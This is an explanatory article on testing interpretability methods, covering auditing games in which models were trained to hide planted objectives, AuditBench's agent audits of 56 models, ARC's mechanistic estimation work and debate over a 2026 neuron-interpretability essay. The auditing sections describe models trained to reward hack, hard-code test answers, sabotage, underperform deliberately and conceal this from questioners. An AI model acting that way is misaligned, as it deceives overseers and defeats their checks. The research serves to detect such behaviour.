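*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which four teams of human auditors looked for an objective planted in a model. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective when people tried to get it to confess. Three of the four teams found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that two of the techniques from that study need no access to the model's internals. One has the model write the user's next message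 instead of its own reply, and the other has it continue raw text outside any conversation. Either can reveal information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

A score of three out of four isn't enough to tell whether reading the model's internals helped. The same auditors would have to try with and without the internal tools, but people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Researchers therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

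### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One version of the model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

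The models' answers often revealed the planted behaviour when the researchers asked about it, so the researchers collected these answers and rewrote them to reveal nothing. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers, and others with a method that also penalises the original ones. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

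The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the investigation as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They have a second language model write many varied prompts, such as openings for the audited model to continue, and don't use the audited model's internals. The same techniques without the second model made no difference, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

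Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools, which read or change activations. They included an SAE, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and two tools that added a direction to the activations to make the model more forthcoming. The five tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

| How they planted the behaviour | How they trained concealment | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
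|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 6.7 points higher |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | About the same |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Penalties for confessing | 3.8 points lower |

White-box tools did help in some cases. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, which surfaced features about regulation. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of the two best prompting tools, so it didn't need access to the model's internals to find the behaviour.

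A tool could also supply the right evidence and still not help. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE identified a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. One of the two steering tools, meant to make the model more honest, made it admit to faults it didn't have, and overall success fell to 22.3%. The agent was one fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the tools better, but the results are still a fair test of whether the tools help in their current form.

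AuditBench is a weak test for false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. An auditor tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. However, the team hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

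In another auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Internal tools might therefore help where questioning fails, but AuditBench provides little evidence that current tools do.

### Is planted structure too easy to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that planting an answer leaves its own traces in the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with planted training objectives to those of the models they were made from. The difference alone revealed what the extra training had been about. The traces remained readable even when the comparison also included the effects of ordinary chat training, which were weaker. A tool that finds such a trace may have detected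 a recent, narrow round of training, and an objective learned gradually from varied data might not leave one.

AuditBench gives some support to this objection. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although the planted behaviours were the same. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that whether a training method makes a behaviour easier to detect also depends on the model, the type of behaviour and the tool. Its one fairly consistent result was that models made with the study's own "integrated" method were often harder to interpret than the others.

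Researchers have tried to answer the objection by making planted models more natural. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible, and remain optimistic about planted models as tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes two checks of how natural a planted model is. The first measures how accurately a classifier can distinguish the planted model's written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's. For a perfectly natural model, accuracy would be 50%. The second looks for words related to the planted behaviour in the difference between the two models' activations, and ideally finds none.

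These checks can expose a model that is obviously artificial, but a model can pass them and still be unrealistic. They are based on the assumption that a realistic model resembles the original in its answers and activations. However, a model that developed a bad objective over months of training might differ from its predecessor in many ways.

Gupta and colleagues defend simple planted circuits as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is persuasive if the planted circuits are easier to find than those in advanced models in every respect that matters to the method. Their networks are small and each has only one task, which should make the circuits easier to find, but the unusually small gradients could make them harder to find for some methods. A failure on InterpBench is therefore strong evidence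 against a method only if the planting didn't cause the failure.

Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Their own tests avoid this problem by using behaviour that nobody planted, and internal tools gave agents no advantage in them. The tests work without ground truth about the model's internals only because the agents predict outputs, which can be checked against the model's actual outputs. A claim about a circuit can't be checked this way.

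### What a result implies for an ordinary network

A method that recovers a planted answer can find structure of that type, in a network of that size, planted in that way. This shows that the method doesn't only produce plausible stories, which most of the methods with failed controls could not show. But the method's next claim about an ordinary network may still be false, and its accuracy on ordinary networks may differ, so that claim still needs its own interventions and controls.

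A failure can generalise to ordinary networks more directly than a success, if there is reason to think those networks are at least as hard to interpret. If an SAE doesn't help an agent identify a behaviour that a model shows frequently and learned from thousands of examples, it would be odd to rely on the same agent and SAE to find a rarer behaviour with a less obvious origin. The failure is evidence against that combination of tool, user and type of model, but it doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations.

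The hardest result to interpret is an audit of an ordinary model that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour, never raises a false alarm, and finds hidden behaviours 58% of the time, as the best AuditBench tool did. After a clean audit, the suspicion should fall to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, it should fall only to about 8%. Both figures assume that the success rate carries over from planted models, which Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim. They say nobody knows which of their training methods best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models.

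These rates matter much less when an audit finds something, because the auditor can test the finding. For example, if a tool suggests that a model favours one country, the auditor can ask the model about comparable disputes between other countries and see whether the preference appears.

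## Can an explanation be tested by calculating what a network will do?

An ordinary network has no planted answer to check an explanation against, but anyone can measure its average behavior, such as how often it answers correctly. If researchers understand how the network works, they should be able to calculate such an average with less effort than measuring it by running the network many times.

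Suppose the hallway lamp has 20 switches, each up half the time, and still lights only when exactly one is up. The earlier network can handle this if A and B add up all 20 inputs. Finding how often the lamp is lit by trying every combination takes 1,048,576 runs. Someone who knows that the output depends only on the number of switches up has just 21 cases to consider. The lamp lights only in the case with one switch up, which covers 20 combinations, so it is lit about 1 time in 52,000. Random sampling would typically need tens of thousands of runs to find it lit even once.

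A second copy of the network does badly on this test because it takes as much work to run as the original. A false explanation may take little work to use, but it gives the wrong number. For example, the false explanation that the lamp is lit whenever any switch is up would imply that the lamp is almost never dark.

### Proofs that an explanation makes shorter

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to shorten formal proofs of a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers on max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K numbers, using sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and on average they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

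The explanation is that the head takes a weighted average over the numbers in the sequence, giving larger numbers more weight, and copies the result to the output. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1, so the largest number usually dominates. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

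The most direct way to prove accuracy is to run the network on every sequence. Gross and colleagues used the structure of the head to find a shorter proof. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, for example, the smaller numbers might pull the average away from 50. The researchers proved that a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more damage than the worst of them does alone. So if the network is right on every sequence made from 50, the final 30 and one other number from the list, such as 12, 50, 12, 30, it must also be right on the original. They therefore only had to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

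An even shorter proof uses the fact that numbers far below the maximum get little weight. The researchers assumed that the most harmful of these numbers was present instead of checking each one separately. The unexplained values in the table are those that someone would still have to fill in by observation if the explanation were correct.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained values | Guaranteed accuracy |
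|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two and assume the worst about the third | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case assumptions | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must hold whatever the unexplained parts do. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces those parts with the most damaging values possible, rather than with zeros or averages. A low guarantee therefore doesn't mean the network is inaccurate, and all the proofs in the table are about the same networks.

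Crude assumptions can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. Taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it assumes that y is 0 in one part and 10 in the other. The third proof in the table avoids some of this loss by including the average effect of one part in the calculation for the other, but the fourth does not.

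The strength of the guarantee can also be used to grade the explanation. Some of the proofs assume that a number's weight depends only on its size. Among the 151 networks, those that fit this assumption more closely tended to get stronger guarantees from proofs of the same length. The relation was loose, however, and accounted for at most 41% of the variation.

The parts of a network with no apparent structure prevent this method from scaling. The head's weights come from a product of several matrices, each of which is close to a simple pattern with small errors. The errors stay small in the actual product, but the researchers didn't know why, so when they simplified each matrix separately they had to assume that the errors combine in the worst way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large for the guarantee to be useful. Similarly, 10,000 errors of 0.01 with random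 signs typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues, whose own networks had only one layer, suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, funded the project but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which ARC published alongside the paper, calls such guarantees "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC proposes mechanistic estimation instead, which means calculating a network's average behaviour from its weights without proving a bound. An estimator can treat unexplained errors as unrelated unless there is evidence of a connection. In the example with 10,000 errors, it would allow for a total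 error of about 1.

A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. If a network chooses between ten answers, one can estimate 10% accuracy without any work. ARC therefore compares mechanistic estimates with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling on average, if it has suitable "advice" about the network's structure.

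ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* illustrates what advice could contribute. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need to run the whole system about 10¹⁸ times to expect one catastrophe, and three million runs would almost certainly produce none. But if we know that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each condition's probability from about three million samples and multiply the results. The answer would be rough, because each condition would appear only about three times.

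### From one neuron to many layers

For a single ReLU neuron, calculation is far cheaper than sampling. Let z be the neuron's total before ReLU, and suppose that z is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Then z = m + su, where u is a standard normal variable. The output is zero unless u is greater than −m/s, so the average output is the integral of (m + su)φ(u) from −m/s to infinity, which equals

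mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability that u is below t. With m = 0 and s = 1, the formula gives φ(0), or about 0.399. The output has a standard deviation of 0.584, so an average over 100 random draws has a typical error of 0.584/√100, or about 0.058. Reducing that error to 0.001 would take about 341,000 draws, while the formula takes a few operations.

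The formula is exact only if z is normally distributed, and in later layers it usually isn't. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes the output of one such neuron and subtracts the output of another, independent one. The difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.826, so the formula gives an average output of 0.329, but the correct value is 0.282. The difference isn't normally distributed, because it is exactly zero a quarter of the time.

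Ignoring correlations can be worse. If the two neurons received the same z, the difference and the output would always be 0, but a calculation that assumed independence would still give 0.329. The calculation for the next layer would then start from the wrong means and standard deviations and add its own errors.

Wide layers reduce the first problem because a sum of many independent terms has a nearly normal distribution. With two inputs, the formula's answer was 17% too high. With 256 inputs of the same kind, half added and half subtracted, the error was about 0.04%.

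### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) carried out ARC's most detailed test of the idea in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who disputed Makelov and colleagues' findings.) They studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. For each network, they calculated the average of every output without running the network.

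Their method tracks quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a layer's activations are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. In the subtraction example, correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, which is closer to the true value of 0.282. The method calculates cumulants up to some order K in each layer from those in the layer before.

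With K = 2 and n neurons per layer, the method takes about as much computation as running n samples, apart from constant factors. Its squared error is proportional to 1/n², compared with 1/n for n samples. Wu and colleagues proved that a version of the method can beat sampling by a factor of n when the target error is small enough. The proof treats depth as fixed and assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial instead of ReLU, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. When the researchers left out two adjustments, one of which gives each neuron's variance special treatment, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

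The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to check the estimates. With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight hidden layers, these versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

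Depth is a problem because the squared error grows roughly in proportion to Lᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. When K is 4, doubling the depth multiplies the error by about 16, while sampling error does not grow with depth. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) acknowledge in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the methods "break down as the depth grows", and their contest started with networks of eight hidden layers.

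These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. In the current code, steps that account for few of the operations take most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

The results for rare events are perhaps more important, because sampling works least well for them. If an event has a small probability p, an estimate from N samples has a squared error of about p/N, while guessing zero has a squared error of p². Guessing zero is therefore better whenever p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value in a network with four hidden layers would exceed a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. At probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000, their typical error was still less than 30% of the probability.

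### Tiny trained networks

Trained networks are much harder. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update a small group of neurons after each.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate of the accuracy |
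|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Almost exact, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each wedge, the network's preference between the two positions is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are nearly equal. This gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

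ARC also has a stricter standard, surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A check with two equally likely outcomes counts as one bit of surprise, and a match to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11. For the smallest network, ARC counted 40 bits in total: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four wedges and 22 for the two close matches. ARC calls an explanation complete if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. Checking every region of a much deeper network would not meet it, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

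In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out the approximate roles of 5 of the 16 neurons. One holds the largest number seen before the latest input, and others help compare the latest input with the largest number that remains when one recent number is left out. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these comparisons help locate the largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those it had designed. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC had no way to calculate the effect of its approximations.

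Keane, a reader who took up the puzzle, found that the network got every answer right when all inputs except the two largest were set to zero. This suggests that the smaller numbers cause the mistakes, but the finding comes from running the network and doesn't provide a way to calculate how often those mistakes occur. ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the network's accuracy at least as efficiently as sampling does. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC proposes testing each method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. In June 2026, Hilton and colleagues still described even tiny trained networks as challenging.

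### Does a good estimate amount to an explanation?

A calculation can be accurate even if people can't understand the numbers in it. With 256 neurons per layer and K = 2, Wu and colleagues' method produces 32,896 different variances and covariances for each layer, and nobody has to know what any of them represents. ARC accepts this and says that its approach is "perhaps not" interpretability. A summary of a talk by Hilton, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could still provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That definition would count an unreadable table as an interpretation, which seems too lenient. It would also be too strict in other cases, because it would exclude correct knowledge that does not yet produce a good estimate, and ARC may have such knowledge about all five neurons in the 432-weight network.

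According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center's main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This does not require anyone to read the calculation. But the estimates are difficult to verify, because researchers can check an estimator against sampling only when the event is common enough to sample, and they need it most for events too rare to sample. A readable explanation would give them another way to look for mistakes.

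The other objection is that random networks contain nothing learned. This makes them a useful null model, but it also means that success on them is no evidence that a method can find what a network learned in training. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC describes its result as part of the "base case" of a proof by induction. It expects the "inductive step", which would extend the method to trained networks, to be much more difficult.

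Random networks are still relevant because structureless errors caused the compact proofs to fail. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. Their current method could help with the random part, but it doesn't identify the structured part. When they used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because its accuracy is guaranteed only for random weights.

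The original hallway lamp shows how such a method can miss learned structure. "Switch 1 is up", "switch 2 is up" and "the lamp is lit" are each true half the time, and any two of them are independent, but all three are never true together. A method that tracked only means and covariances would find no connection between them and might put the probability of all three being true at one in eight. The third cumulant reveals the connection. If ten switches controlled the lamp and flipping any of them changed its state, the connection would appear only in the eleventh cumulant, and each additional order multiplies the computation required by roughly the width of the network. An explanation such as "the lamp is lit when an odd number of switches are up" gives the same information in one sentence.

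Researchers could test an explanation of a trained network more fairly by comparing two estimates of what the network will do, made with the same amount of compute. One would use the explanation, and the other would treat the weights as random. If the explanation captures something the network learned, the first estimate should be more accurate, including on versions of the network that the researchers did not use to develop the explanation.

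## How could the 2026 claim that most neurons have one main job be checked?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, claims that most neurons in networks with billions of weights have one main job, and that researchers can usually recognise it. He published the claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026 and revised the essay on 30 October. His claim is far more optimistic than ARC's findings on its 432-weight network, where ARC could work out the approximate roles of only 5 of the 16 neurons.

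The main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's language model. Cammarata, as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, estimates that roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, and promises the details in a companion paper. IBTimes UK reported in October that this paper had not yet been published. After the revision, HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* still described the findings as unverified and not peer-reviewed.

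### One job with offshoots

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the neuron for cat faces and car fronts famous, and he used to accept superposition as the explanation for such neurons. He now attributes most of them to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up new meanings during training that are related to the ones it already has. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

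If superposition is responsible, many other groupings of features would have worked about as well, so researchers learn almost nothing from which features share a neuron. They have to separate the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If recursive generalization is responsible, they can study the neurons directly.

Researchers could test the claim using copies of a model saved during training. Recursive generalization implies that the "iy" neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself", since "diy" is the link between the other two. They could also train the same network again from different random weights. If the groupings are arbitrary, different features should share neurons the second time. Ruling out superposition would not establish recursive generalization, however, because the on-off neuron that Bricken and colleagues described came to fire for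 two unrelated situations without superposition.

Cammarata's broadest evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1, the image network with the cat and car neuron. When researchers first studied its last layer, they found almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames design flaws, which he says made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. He reports that after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable. This is good evidence that a network's design affects how readable its neurons are, but weaker evidence about why the original neurons were mixed, because a design that relieves overcrowded layers might also reduce superposition.

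The Qwen3-32B figures are for poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, rather than whole neurons. The neurons in the hallway lamp network never output less than zero, but in Qwen3-32B and many other recent models, a neuron multiplies two sums, and the result can be negative. A neuron could respond to legal language at one end and recipes at the other, so that each pole has one job but the neuron has two. If 10% of poles lack a single job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one job at each end, depending on how often two of the poles without a single job belong to the same neuron.

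### The cat and car neuron as a V-shape detector

Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron, 4e:55, detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have. According to HeadTopics, he noticed the pattern in about five seconds after studying the model for thousands of hours. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes inhibit it.

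The introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* describes how to test whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a trait they share. If the trait were sleekness, for instance, snakes and ferrets should activate the neuron too. The article reports that researchers ran such experiments on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars activated them. If a pool table activates 4e:55 strongly, that description was wrong, or at least incomplete, for this neuron. But Cammarata formed his hypothesis by looking at a grid of the neuron's images, so those images can't also test it. The flames and the bullet train count as a test only if he chose them before he saw how the neuron responded.

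A better test would vary the shape and the object separately. Suppose the neuron had these average activations:

| | V shape | No V shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or car | 10 | 3 |
| Anything else | 4 | 0 |

The two rows would be the same if only the shape mattered, and the two columns would be the same if only the object mattered. In this invented case both matter, and a V-shaped cat activates the neuron more than the sum of the separate effects (7), so "V-shape detector" would be only part of the explanation. Cammarata's revision of 30 October moves towards such a mixed account. He originally wrote that 4e:55 was a V-shape neuron, not a cat and car neuron. In the revised essay, as HeadTopics describes it, he accepts that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common underlying feature.

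Another of Cammarata's examples would allow a more precise test. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. If that explains the neuron, then among new strings it should respond to "cHJv", which is Base64 for "pro", but not to "Y29u", which is Base64 for "con". A harder test is "apr", which becomes "YXBy" and so shares no characters with "cHJv". A neuron that responded to both, but not to similar strings without "pr", would be responding to the decoded letters and not just to one familiar sequence.

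### How researchers score a description

Checking whether most neurons have one main job requires a score that researchers can apply to thousands of neurons, because hand-picked examples can't show what most neurons do. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), part of a project that Cammarata says he started. They studied neurons in GPT-2 XL using a stronger model, GPT-4. GPT-4 first read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. Then, using only the description, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Its square is the share of the variation in the actual activations that a straight-line relation with the predictions accounts for.

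A description can score well and still miss much of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 8, and GPT-4 uses the description to predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8. The predictions have a correlation of 0.875 with the activations and account for 77% of their variation, even though they miss one of the two tokens that activated the neuron.

A low score is also ambiguous. The neuron may have no simple meaning, or GPT-4 may have written a bad description of a simple neuron or made bad predictions from a good description. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only 5,203 (1.7%) had descriptions that captured more than half of the variation. This figure measures how often the whole procedure worked with the tools of 2023, so the share of neurons with a single meaning could have been higher.

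In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring of these descriptions in two ways. They checked whether each neuron was active on text that fit its description and inactive on text that didn't, and they intervened on the neuron to see whether it influenced the model's use of the described concept. The descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such influence.

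Researchers can easily miss the first kind of error when they look mainly at strong activations. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 passages, and its label fits 90 of the 100 passages with the strongest activations but only 300 of the other 900. The label is right for 90% of the top 100 passages and 39% of all 1,000. If the average activation is 8 for the top 100 and 1 for the rest, the passages that fit the label account for about 60% of the neuron's total activation.

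None of them includes passages that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. If the label fits 1,950 passages in the whole collection, the neuron is active on only 390 of them, or 20%. Saying that the neuron detects whatever the label describes would then be misleading, even if the label correctly described every strong activation.

An input that activates a neuron weakly and doesn't fit its label may not reveal a second job. In *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article about the curve neurons in InceptionV1, researchers classified images at different levels of activation. Edges and angles activated the neurons weakly, which the researchers described as a natural extension of the way the network detects curves. In the invented example, the 600 passages that don't fit the label could likewise be near misses, or they could be about something unrelated. Before graders see the passages, they therefore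 need a rule for telling these cases apart.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not a series

According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. This figure, the 1.7% from the first GPT-2 XL result and the 90% from the Qwen3-32B audit measure different things, so they do not form a trend.

| Result | Model | What researchers counted | Standard |
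|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons | GPT-4's description captures more than half of the variation |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons in a random sample of 500 | One main meaning, judged with modern AI tools |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first two figures are for the same model, so the gap between them can't come from the network becoming more readable. Chance can't explain it either. If only 1.7% of neurons met the second standard, a sample of 500 would contain about 8 or 9 of them, not 350. The gap must come from better descriptions, a more lenient standard, or both. To find out how much each contributed, researchers could score Cammarata's new descriptions of the 500 neurons by the 2023 method. If 60% of them passed, better descriptions would explain most of the gap, but if only 5% passed,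 the more lenient standard would.

The 70% figure is for neurons in GPT-2 XL and the 90% figure is for poles in Qwen3-32B, so both the model and the unit changed. Some of the increase could be real, since Cammarata argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. But if auditors counted poles in both models and found 85% in GPT-2 XL, most of the apparent improvement would have come from the change of unit. According to HeadTopics, the Qwen3-32B figures also depend on particular thresholds, as the three percentages for the invented neuron did.

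Mowshowitz, who considers the essay good work that some readers have oversold, likewise says the rise from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like improvement. Cammarata's result for GPT-2 XL is still interesting, because few researchers in 2023 would have guessed that a person with good tools could assign one main meaning to 70% of its neurons, even by a lenient standard.

### What the critics dispute

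Some people outside the field were enthusiastic about the essay. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Leo Gao, who defends the goal of complete understanding, was among those who thought it was merely fine, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded with a critical parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions, IBTimes UK reported.

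Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His most direct objection is that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. He has some grounds for this. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as having a few grouped meanings, because they are similar from the network's point of view. Cammarata also argues that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't yet found a good explanation.

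How many meanings a neuron has depends partly on the concepts available to the person counting. An earlier forum post, *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, based partly on exploring GPT-2 XL, illustrates this with an imagined culture that has separate concepts for a gate that people walk through and a gate for vehicles. To someone from that culture, the English word "gate" might seem to have two meanings. But if an observer can always broaden the concept until everything fits, no neuron can count against the claim. The Hyperdimensional blog post *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. A neuron could work that way, but Italy makes a great many things, and a determined reader could probably find a similar connection in a list of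 items drawn at random.

Nanda also doubts that labels for individual neurons would be enough. His example, reported by Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that, together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Neither label would reveal the plan. He also argues, according to HeadTopics, that full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect to form circuits. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 neurons to control subject-verb agreement. If 90% of neurons had one main job, a typical set of that size would include about ten that didn't, and even perfect labels for the other 90 would not explain how they work together.

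Cammarata's essay partly answers this question. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved word limits what the others can be, so labels for many neurons should help researchers understand the rest. Mowshowitz quotes his further argument that mapping the whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. This is plausible, but a wrong label that nobody corrects also limits what researchers will accept for the neurons around it. Cammarata calls the last step of his argument, that this approach may be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

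Other critics think the claim is premature or misleading. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the stricter tests by Huang and colleagues, called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He thinks the field's basic problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

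Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they are answers to different questions. Cammarata asks whether a person can say what a neuron is mainly for. Hilton's organisation wants to calculate a network's behaviour from its weights, and knowing roughly what some neurons did was not enough for that even in the 432-weight network. By that standard, a network might be almost entirely unexplained even if every neuron had a good label.

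### A test that could refute the claim

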